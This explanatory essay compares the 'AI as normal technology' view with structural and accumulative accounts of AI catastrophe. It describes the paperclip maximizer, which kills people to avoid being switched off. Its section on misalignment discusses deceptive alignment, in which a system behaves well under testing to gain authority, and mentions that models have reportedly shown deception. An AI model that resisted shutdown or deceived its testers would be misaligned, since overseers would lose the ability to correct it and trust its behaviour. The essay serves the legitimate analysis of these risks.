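# AI as Normal Technology and Structural Risk: What the Two Views Share and Where They Part

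## The debate and its terms

AI as normal technology and structural risk are two views of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to society and how it would happen. The first takes its name from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The normal-technology view holds that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, that firms and public bodies will adopt it slowly, and that people can keep it under control. The structural view holds that AI could cause a catastrophe by changing economies, states and cultures, without any AI system seizing power. People on both sides worry that power will become concentrated and that democratic institutions will weaken, but they disagree about how severe the consequences could be.

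### The usual story of AI catastrophe

Both groups set out their positions against an older account of how AI might destroy humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces that account from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who systematized it in the 2000s. The account centres on a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities in all areas.

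The argument rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have decent aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost every final goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration combines the two: someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it kills them. Their bodies and everything they live on contain usable material, so it takes that too. The machine does this without malice or malfunction, because it is pursuing the goal it was given and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

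Writers in this tradition usually picture catastrophe as one event. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of bad things that add up, and she therefore calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Much of the dispute between the normal-technology and structural authors is about what danger remains if we set that event aside.

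### Accidents, misuse and structure

In early 2019, analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that February, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that these two categories left something out.

In their scheme, an accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption or to automate phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Structural risk is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions. It can arise even when the system works exactly as its makers intended and the people who use it mean well.

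Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A state that could strike first holds back because its rival would still have enough weapons left to strike in return. Suppose that AI makes surveillance data much easier to process, allowing one state to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from detection. The rival then has reason to fear that a first strike would disarm it. In a crisis, it comes under pressure to escalate before that can happen, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is. They drew a parallel with the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables helped to bring on the First World War by forcing governments into rapid, all-or-nothing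 mobilisation.

The structural case differs from the other two in whether one person could reduce the danger by acting differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented the accident, and deterring or thwarting the criminal would have prevented the misuse. In the nuclear case, replacing any single decision-maker would leave the risk about the same, because the next one would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the slide.

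Incentives also shape the technology. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the case a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The death can therefore have an accidental immediate cause and earlier structural causes. The three categories describe where to look for causes, and one event may have causes in more than one of them.

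The definition of structural risk does not specify how large the harm must be. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include nuclear war, markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large companies, workers who lose jobs because capital has become the cheaper substitute, and the erosion of privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the last three. Showing that structural harm could end in catastrophe, and not only that AI causes it, takes a further argument, which writers on structural risk set out to supply in 2024 and 2025.

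The meaning of "structural" has also broadened with use. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, an essay on AI policy in Africa, take their category of "structural safety" from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but they include in it the possibility that advanced systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare, as in the paperclip story. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 sense, a rogue machine is not a structural risk, although structural pressures may lead a company to build one carelessly.

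### When a harm is existential

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The wording goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper on the subject. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it through Bostrom's 2012 revision to the short form Ord adopted in 2020.

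In everyday speech "existential" often means little more than "very serious", but its technical sense is much narrower. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considers a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Both would be horrors on an enormous scale, and a persecuted people could be wiped out. He nevertheless classes them as "endurable" for humanity, because the test is whether humanity could eventually recover, not the number of victims.

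An existential catastrophe also does not require extinction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three forms it could take: a world without people, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond repair, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form. Bostrom's Reich would be an unrecoverable dystopia if the ten years never ended. Nor is extinction catastrophic in itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so the catastrophe must lie in extinction coming prematurely.

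Ord's third form matters most for a debate about institutions. A society can stay populated and busy after permanently losing the power to change its own course. But nobody can observe in advance that a loss is permanent. Calling a loss of freedom permanent means forecasting that no later election, revolt, reform or economic crisis will reverse it, and reasonable people can look at the same decline and disagree about that forecast for a long time.

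### The texts of 2024 and 2025

Kasirzadeh posted the first version of her paper in January 2024 and revised it a year later for publication in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. She objected to researchers treating existential risks, which they associated with superintelligence, as separate from "social" or "ethical" risks such as disinformation, discrimination and surveillance. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as existentially serious. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis holds that smaller social harms may build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

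There is some evidence that the habit extends to who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the co-authorships of 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Co-authorship is a rough guide to opinion, however. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so individuals are less sharply divided than their collaborations.

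*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) added a second slow route to existential catastrophe. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden jump in what AI can do or any AI plotting against people. The paper's six authors include Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and the machine learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud. They hold that such a loss would be permanent and would therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

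Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group could accept the paperclip story. They object that it has drawn attention away from a slower danger, and a reader could consistently fear both. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay followed on 15 April 2025, set the story aside because they find it implausible. They argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and that a machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip maker would fail the early tests. They want policymakers to attend to what they call systemic harms, which people and organisations cause when they use AI to advance their own interests.

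Narayanan and Kapoor write that the change of focus they recommend roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. They add that the slower risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". Kulveit's group subtitled its paper "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development". Narayanan and Kapoor use "systemic" for harms below the existential level, while Kulveit's group uses it for a way of reaching that level.

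The scenario *AI 2027*, published in the same month as the normal-technology essay, presents a third position, that AI will radically transform the world within a decade. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of what the two sides could agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable statement with the structural authors, so any agreement between those two groups has to be found by reading their texts side by side.

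### Shared worries and cruxes

A crux is a question that would change a side's conclusion if that side answered it differently. Most disagreements are not about cruxes, and two sides can easily argue at length about a question that matters to only one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had replied to their essay and was surprised that it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then make still better ones. This is a crux for Alexander because his expectations of rapid change depend largely on whether the process could start soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think the AI community is nowhere near it, but they could change their minds about that and keep their conclusion. They think the main obstacles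 to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, in the world that has to adopt them, and that better technical design does not remove those obstacles.

Refuting the paperclip story would not settle the disagreement between the normal-technology and structural authors. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor proved that no machine will ever seize power, Kulveit's group could accept the proof and keep their whole argument, because no step of it involves a seizure.

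Agreement can mislead in the same way. Both groups agree that AI might concentrate power, throw people out of work or weaken democracy, but this shows only that they think these harms are possible and bad. They may still disagree about how likely each harm is, whether it will stop by itself and what to do about it, and so could vote differently on the same bill. On the concentration of power, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the defence often lies in making powerful AI more widely available. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, list the easy spread of capabilities with both peaceful and hostile uses among the things that might make a situation more dangerous.

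A more likely crux is whether people will remain in the work as AI advances. Bostrom could call a ten-year Reich endurable because humanity could recover from it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, which left people some influence and caused the system to fail in the end if it did not meet their basic needs. If AI did the work, they argue, that limit would no longer be guaranteed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in the work, with a growing share of their jobs consisting of controlling AI. Someone on either side who changed their mind about that expectation would have much less reason to keep their view of whether the slow harms are survivable or permanent.

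## What the normal-technology authors dismiss and what they fear

The expectation that people will stay in the work is part of a wider account of how technologies reach society. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from that account, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that losing human control of AI belongs near the bottom of their concerns, and that inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline belong near the top. They argue for the first conclusion at length and for the second very briefly.

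### What "normal" means

"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI normal in three senses. It describes today's AI as a tool, not as something like a separate species. It predicts that AI will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, transforming the economy over decades while people keep control of it. It also recommends that people treat AI as a tool and stay in charge, which in its view requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

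Someone could accept that AI is a normal technology today and doubt that it will remain one. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls the view as much a prescription as a prediction and allows that human choices could still bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. The prescription lends the prediction some support, since AI is more likely to remain a tool if people treat it as one and build the checks that a powerful tool needs.

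Narayanan and Kapoor offer their prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It extends to a world with AI much more advanced than today's, and they don't try to predict what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

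The normal-technology authors start by rejecting technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own properties settle what it does to society. They object above all to the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They argue that social effects emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. As a small piece of evidence, the guide cites a 2021 forecast of what 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society were, overall, not even right in direction, as he has conceded.

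In June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected to the word "normal" because AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The guide, published that September, largely agrees, and says that "normal" was never meant to imply mundane or predictable. Most observers had not expected AI companions to become popular, or the delusions that people had begun to call "AI psychosis", and the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent had not materialised. The two authors do not sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) correctly describes their AI as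 a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend work they admire, predicts that the label will invite misinterpretation, and counts this in the label's favour.

Without these misreadings, the normal-technology thesis is that a long chain of causal steps separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many of those steps. The guide describes this as a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who already thinks that way. News about capabilities therefore has little bearing on it. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some of them warmed to the normal-technology view, the normal-technology authors replied that these converts had probably misunderstood it, since the view predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. However, they write that their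 whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, and that if it is wrong, it will probably be wrong wholesale.

### From invention to diffusion

The chain has three main stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Diffusion is the social process through which their use spreads, and it may require firms, laws and habits to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and gives each of the four resulting stages its own measure and speed limits.

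| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
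| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limit on invention matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But they say their case would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still be slow.

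"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates its view of innovation with two systems that improved through feedback. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. With self-driving cars, better technology allows driving in more realistic conditions, which yields better data, which improves the technology. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, whereas errors in simulated chess games do no harm. Where errors have serious consequences and simulation is inadequate, the paper predicts that development will be more like that of self-driving cars.

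On early adoption, they distinguish having access to a system from using it. One widely reported study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. These figures are old for this field, and they illustrate the distinction better than they measure use today. The guide also concedes that people once had years to get used to a technology while its price fell and access spread, whereas a new AI capability now reaches everyone at once. In its view, this has probably sped up diffusion slightly and made it feel dramatically faster.

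Adoption is slowest where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, for instance whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will suffer maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its input variables was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone having already spotted the sepsis.

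Adaptation can take a generation. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Some institutions take even longer, such as air traffic control, which the guide mentions as still running on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

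Slow diffusion would hinder a machine that needs access to factories, power grids and armies before it can do much harm. But inequality and mass surveillance grow through diffusion, as firms and governments find uses for AI that suit them. Although slow diffusion gives a society more time to notice these harms, they increase with every successful adoption, even when the system works perfectly.

### Misalignment as a speculative risk

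Narayanan and Kapoor call a system misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody means any harm, but the design or instruction the system follows fails to capture what the person wanted. The paperclip maximizer is the extreme case. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Any risk is speculative in the everyday sense, so they define the word.

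"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that there is epistemic uncertainty, which research might resolve, about whether its true size is zero. The asteroid YR4 is an example of epistemic uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course for the Earth or not, so the real odds were 0 or 100%, and the 2% reflected only imprecise measurements. Further observations settled the matter. The essay calls uncertainty stochastic when it depends on events that have yet to happen. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, better instruments won't settle the question, because the outcome depends on future decisions and accidents. The essay argues that misalignment is speculative because the case for it rests on assumptions about AI systems that may turn out to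 be false.

If a risk is speculative in this sense, society should investigate the assumptions behind it before accepting burdensome measures that make sense only if those assumptions are true. "Speculative" does not mean "improbable" here, and a 2% chance of impact was reason enough to keep watching the asteroid.

The asteroid comparison fits misalignment poorly in one respect, because the asteroid's course was already fixed while astronomers were measuring it. Whether anyone builds a dangerously misaligned system depends partly on what companies choose to design and how much authority they choose to give it, so in this respect the risk is more like nuclear war. Even if researchers established that present systems do not meet the assumptions of the paperclip story, that finding could stop being true when developers changed their methods. "AI as Normal Technology" rejects technological determinism,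 so it has particular reason to accept this point. It comes close to doing so when it warns that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment.

They think the assumptions are false mainly because organisations try a system out on minor tasks first. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with that flaw would therefore never be in a position to threaten people on a large scale.

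Two things could break the argument. The first is an organisation that tests badly. The essay cites the sepsis tool as evidence of slow and careful diffusion, but the tool also passed its developer's tests and went into hospitals with a serious fault. That fault was found, and the argument requires only that such faults be found while the stakes are still limited. A fault that stayed hidden during minor tasks and appeared only in major ones would be a more serious problem.

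A system that behaved well to gain authority would have that kind of fault. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in April 2025 that leading models had already shown some deception. People who expect superintelligence consider this the decisive problem because they think a sufficiently capable system would defeat any test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an important engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on outside safeguards that do not depend on the system's honesty, such as financial controls and safety regulation. Whether this answer is sufficient depends on how far AI can surpass people who have AI tools of their own, and so on Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human control.

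### The harms they fear

Part III of the essay considers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, then closes with fewer than 300 words on systemic risks, in an essay of more than 15,000. Narayanan and Kapoor use "systemic risks" to mean large-scale harms that go beyond the immediate effects of any particular AI system but fall short of catastrophe.

*AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven risks. Three concern work and wealth: massive job losses in specific occupations, worsening labour conditions and increasing inequality. Another is the entrenchment of bias and discrimination. Three affect what people know and whom they believe, through the erosion of social trust, the pollution of the information ecosystem and the decline of the free press. The other four are the concentration of power, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and the enabling of authoritarianism.

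The qualification "in specific occupations" matters because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to make human labour superfluous. They foresee heavy losses for some workers, while most keep a job of some kind. Copywriters and translators had already seen substantial losses when the two were writing. In his slides, Narayanan compares AI's effect on jobs to that of the internet, which decimated some professions but assisted people in the vast majority of jobs. If their list began with the general replacement of workers, it would be much closer to the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

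The essay's list of harms omits environmental damage. Jotwell includes it among the present harms of generative AI, and observes that the essay's argument does not count against laws on those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own, so their analysis does not cover the nuclear case with which Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk.

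*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws the boundary of "systemic" differently from the essay. Its categories for democracy, discrimination and the economy are much like the essay's, but it adds one called "control", which covers misaligned and rogue AI. It also suggests that the risks are interconnected and may amplify one another. The essay presents its eleven harms side by side, although several are plausible causes of others. For example, mass surveillance and the loss of a free press would each make authoritarian rule easier.

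### Why they rank these harms first

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim in this passage is that if AI is normal technology, the systemic harms are far more important than the catastrophic ones. They give their reason in a single sentence. With details filled in from the rest of the essay, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. If AI is normal technology, people and organisations control it.
2. The harm it does therefore comes mainly from people and organisations using it to advance their own interests.
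3. Regulation, security defences and step-by-step testing can keep accidents, misuse and misalignment from ending in catastrophe.
4. Societies already contain instabilities, and people who use AI for their own interests will amplify them.
5. Earlier transformative technologies, the Industrial Revolution above all, caused disruption of this kind on a great scale.
6. So the systemic harms deserve far more attention than the catastrophic ones.

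The ranking depends on a claim about regulation, defences and testing that does not appear in the passage. That people use AI to advance their own interests explains why inequality remains a danger when nobody fears a rogue machine, but it does not explain why inequality should rank above terrorism, because terrorists also use AI for their own ends. Terrorism ranks lower because of separate arguments about misuse, namely that defences against phishing, hacking and biological weapons work best away from the AI model, in email filters or in controls on dangerous materials, and that AI often helps defenders more than attackers.

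In a May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about labour from their argument about misuse. They expect slow effects on the labour market because organisations will adopt AI slowly. Their view of misuse depends instead on the balance between attackers and defenders, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Thompson accepts the labour argument but remains much more worried than they are about cyber-attacks and biological risks. His positions are consistent, and even if AI turns out to be normal in every economic respect, he need not agree that inequality matters more than catastrophe.

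The ranking of risks also depends on the method used to compare them. Someone who multiplies each outcome's probability by its badness might rank a tiny chance of extinction above a near-certain rise in inequality. "AI as Normal Technology" rejects this method because AI catastrophe has no class of similar past events from which to infer a probability and no precise model from which to deduce one. It argues that the estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and that the badness of extinction depends on contested moral values. A reader who shares the paper's picture of AI but trusts such estimates could therefore rank the risks differently.

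The claim that AI amplifies existing instabilities matters most to the dispute with the structural authors, and it is the least developed. On this view, the harm originates in conflicts that would exist without AI. This fits the normal-technology authors' rejection of determinism, and it implies that reducing inequality or supporting the press is worthwhile however AI develops. The claim leaves open how strong the amplification is and whether its results feed back into the instabilities.

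The computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad describes a possible loop of this kind. According to *AI risks for democracy, the economy and civil rights* in Communications of the ACM, she told a scientific meeting that democracy had declined worldwide over ten years, in part because of instability within democratic systems, and that AI that amplifies false information increases this instability. If lower trust in turn makes people readier to believe false information, the harm would grow with each round. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, starts from nearly the same premise as Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that AI can corrode liberal democracy without malicious users or malfunctions, just by amplifying existing trends, especially the concentration of capital. But he concludes that the result could be an irreversible shift to a different political and economic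 order. The premise that AI amplifies existing trends is therefore compatible with a permanent loss, and ruling that out requires a further argument.

Amplification also probably doesn't cover everything they have in mind. People who develop delusions in long conversations with a chatbot may well have been vulnerable beforehand, but the guide presents such cases as unforeseen effects of a new technology, which goes beyond amplifying an existing instability. The essay had recommended resilience mainly against potential catastrophes, and the guide admits that the essay should have been clearer about the role of resilience against more diffuse harms.

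### "The current path of capitalism"

Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kasirzadeh's concern still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while theirs is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They do not elaborate, but their remarks elsewhere suggest what they mean. In the introduction, they expect the downsides of normal AI to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, and cite *Power and Progress* (2023) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In Part IV, they list terrorism, cyberwarfare and the undermining of democracy as dangers, along with the one they consider most common, "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities".

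In the slides, Narayanan uses a slightly different phrase, telling his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". The word "unchecked" suggests that he objects to the lack of limits on companies, not to markets as such. The essay relies on markets for much of its optimism about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will keep people in control of AI mainly because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to make business sense. They also observe that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, overtook more reckless makers of self-driving cars.

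Whether markets prevent harm or cause it may depend on who bears the cost. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that companies race to cut corners on safety when they can push the cost on to others, and that the race stops when regulators make them bear it. A maker of self-driving cars can lose its licence, as Cruise did, but a company whose products weaken local newspapers or hold down wages faces no comparable penalty. The essay's discussion of social media shows what can follow. Harm from recommendation algorithms is very hard to attribute, the research is still contested, market forces were arguably too weak to protect the public, and regulators were slow to act. The essay also describes many deals between AI companies and news publishers as exploitative, because publishers cannot bargain collectively. These observations would supply much of the mechanism missing from the essay's list of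 systemic harms, but the essay does not make the connection.

"AI as Normal Technology" also does not explain how economic gains turn into political power, when a concentration of power becomes hard to reverse, or what would stop the deterioration. Above all, it gives no argument for the judgement that these harms are unlikely to be existential. Part III labels them "non-catastrophic but systemic risks" before discussing them. The judgement is also bold, because the authors decline to describe the world beyond the next stage of AI. An existential catastrophe is by definition permanent, so calling one unlikely is a forecast about the period they leave out.

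In its discussion of accidents, *AI as Normal Technology* says that a company that deploys AI carelessly will usually go out of business, but that if it is big and powerful enough "it might take down civilization with it". The paper's example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves and causes a catastrophic loss of data. The paper answers that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and that this is precisely why it proposes a policy of resilience and decentralisation. Concentration of power is one of the eleven harms that the paper places below the level of catastrophe, yet in this example it makes a catastrophe possible.

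## Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe and the objections to it

Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the harms AI causes feed back into the instabilities that cause them. Kasirzadeh describes how, through that feedback, harms much like those on their list, such as surveillance, job losses and false information, could lead to the end of civilisation.

On Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is large because the event that causes it is large. On her accumulative hypothesis, the event may be modest, but it causes an irreversible collapse because earlier disruptions have worn down society's resilience, its capacity to withstand a shock and recover. The same blackout or market crash might have caused only a month of disruption twenty years earlier.

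Kasirzadeh sketches both routes on a chart of disruption against time. On the decisive route, disruption rises sharply when a superintelligence arrives. On the accumulative route, it climbs in a zigzag, because societies partly recover from some disruptions while the overall trend gets worse. The time axis has no units, and she says the chart does not predict dates or severity.

Kasirzadeh likens the slow route to the boiling frog, which stays in the pot because the water never heats fast enough to alarm it. The comparison works for the failure to notice but fits the ending badly. The frog dies of the heat itself, whereas the society she describes collapses under a shock that it could once have survived. Her image of a glass that shatters under increasing pressure is closer.

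She also compares AI with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor and the total may do irreversible damage. But while scientists can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, there is no common unit for adding identity theft to unemployment. Her argument therefore depends on how the harms interact, which she examines using systems analysis.

### From a small fault to a collapse

Systems analysis is the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. Researchers have used it to examine how shocks spread through banks and where the climate might tip from one state to another. Kasirzadeh uses it to divide a catastrophe into four stages.

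It begins with a disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. This then spreads along connections, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a market, or one failed power station brings down others on the grid. Next, the disturbance can grow through an error cascade, in which one AI system's flawed output becomes the input of others, or through a feedback loop, in which it returns to where it started, stronger each time. Finally, the system reaches a critical threshold, where a small further push changes its behaviour abruptly.

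Kasirzadeh treats the world as the system and concentrates on three parts of it. In the economy, AI takes over routine mental tasks, especially in middle-skilled services, and most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt. In politics, governments fund and regulate AI, which gives them new means of persuasion and surveillance. Citizens resist the surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. In the military, AI changes the balance of power between states, which influences what kind of AI they fund. Changes in any of the three affect the others.

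A superintelligence would reach nearly every part of society, and nothing would limit it the way a shortage of prey limits predators. Ordinary AI systems affect only some parts at a time, and at first society can correct the damage. Kasirzadeh claims that this capacity shrinks as disruptions pile up, so each new one is more likely to worsen existing problems.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis then depends on where the threshold lies, but she leaves locating it to others. She says this would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert judgement and constant monitoring. Without a known threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test. A society that suffers many of these harms without collapsing might be close to the threshold or far from it, or there might be no threshold.

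Kasirzadeh anticipates part of this objection, that the model is too complex to predict anything with. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that the paperclip story leaves out, and that monitors could watch for early signs of instability. She also calls for computer simulations to validate the hypothesis. Her reply is a good reason to monitor the interactions, but it is not evidence that they lead to a collapse.

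### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI agents manage much of domestic and industrial life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. She spells out only some of the links between the five harms, so a few of the connections below are inferences from her account.

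Manipulation comes first, as fake videos and false stories pollute public information until rational debate becomes nearly impossible. AI assistants adapt their persuasion to the way each person responds, and each success makes the person easier to persuade again. The public then has trouble agreeing on what has gone wrong, which slows its response to everything that follows.

Insecurity takes three forms in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Criminals break in through household devices, steal identities on a wide scale and assemble networks of hijacked machines that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People can no longer check whether a document is authentic or a message comes from a friend. Kasirzadeh calls this last form epistemic insecurity, and it makes the other two harder to deal with because people struggle to tell an official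 warning about an attack from a fake one.

Frightened governments have reason to watch their citizens more closely, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, when emergency measures sped up the adoption of AI monitoring. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, mass surveillance has spread through democracies and dictatorships alike by 2040. Kasirzadeh points to early signs in the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme, the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the Polish state's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. People who think they may be watched censor themselves, so governments hear less about their own mistakes.

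In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the economy loses nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and one centred on China, each with its own technology and finance, so the states that would have to cooperate in an emergency are already at odds.

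Infringements of rights, such as discriminatory profiling and routine breaches of privacy, treat people unjustly, often with nobody held accountable. They remove another defence, because people who fear being watched are less likely to protest against this treatment.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, already destabilized by AI, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Previously minor faults in AI systems worsen in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and recovery may become impossible.

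The job and wealth figures are part of Kasirzadeh's fictional scenario, and she offers no evidence that 2040 will look like this. The thought experiment can still show that the steps fit together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* noted that election manipulation has been slow to arrive, which is stronger evidence against an early date for the scenario than against its mechanism.

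Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Taking the attackers out

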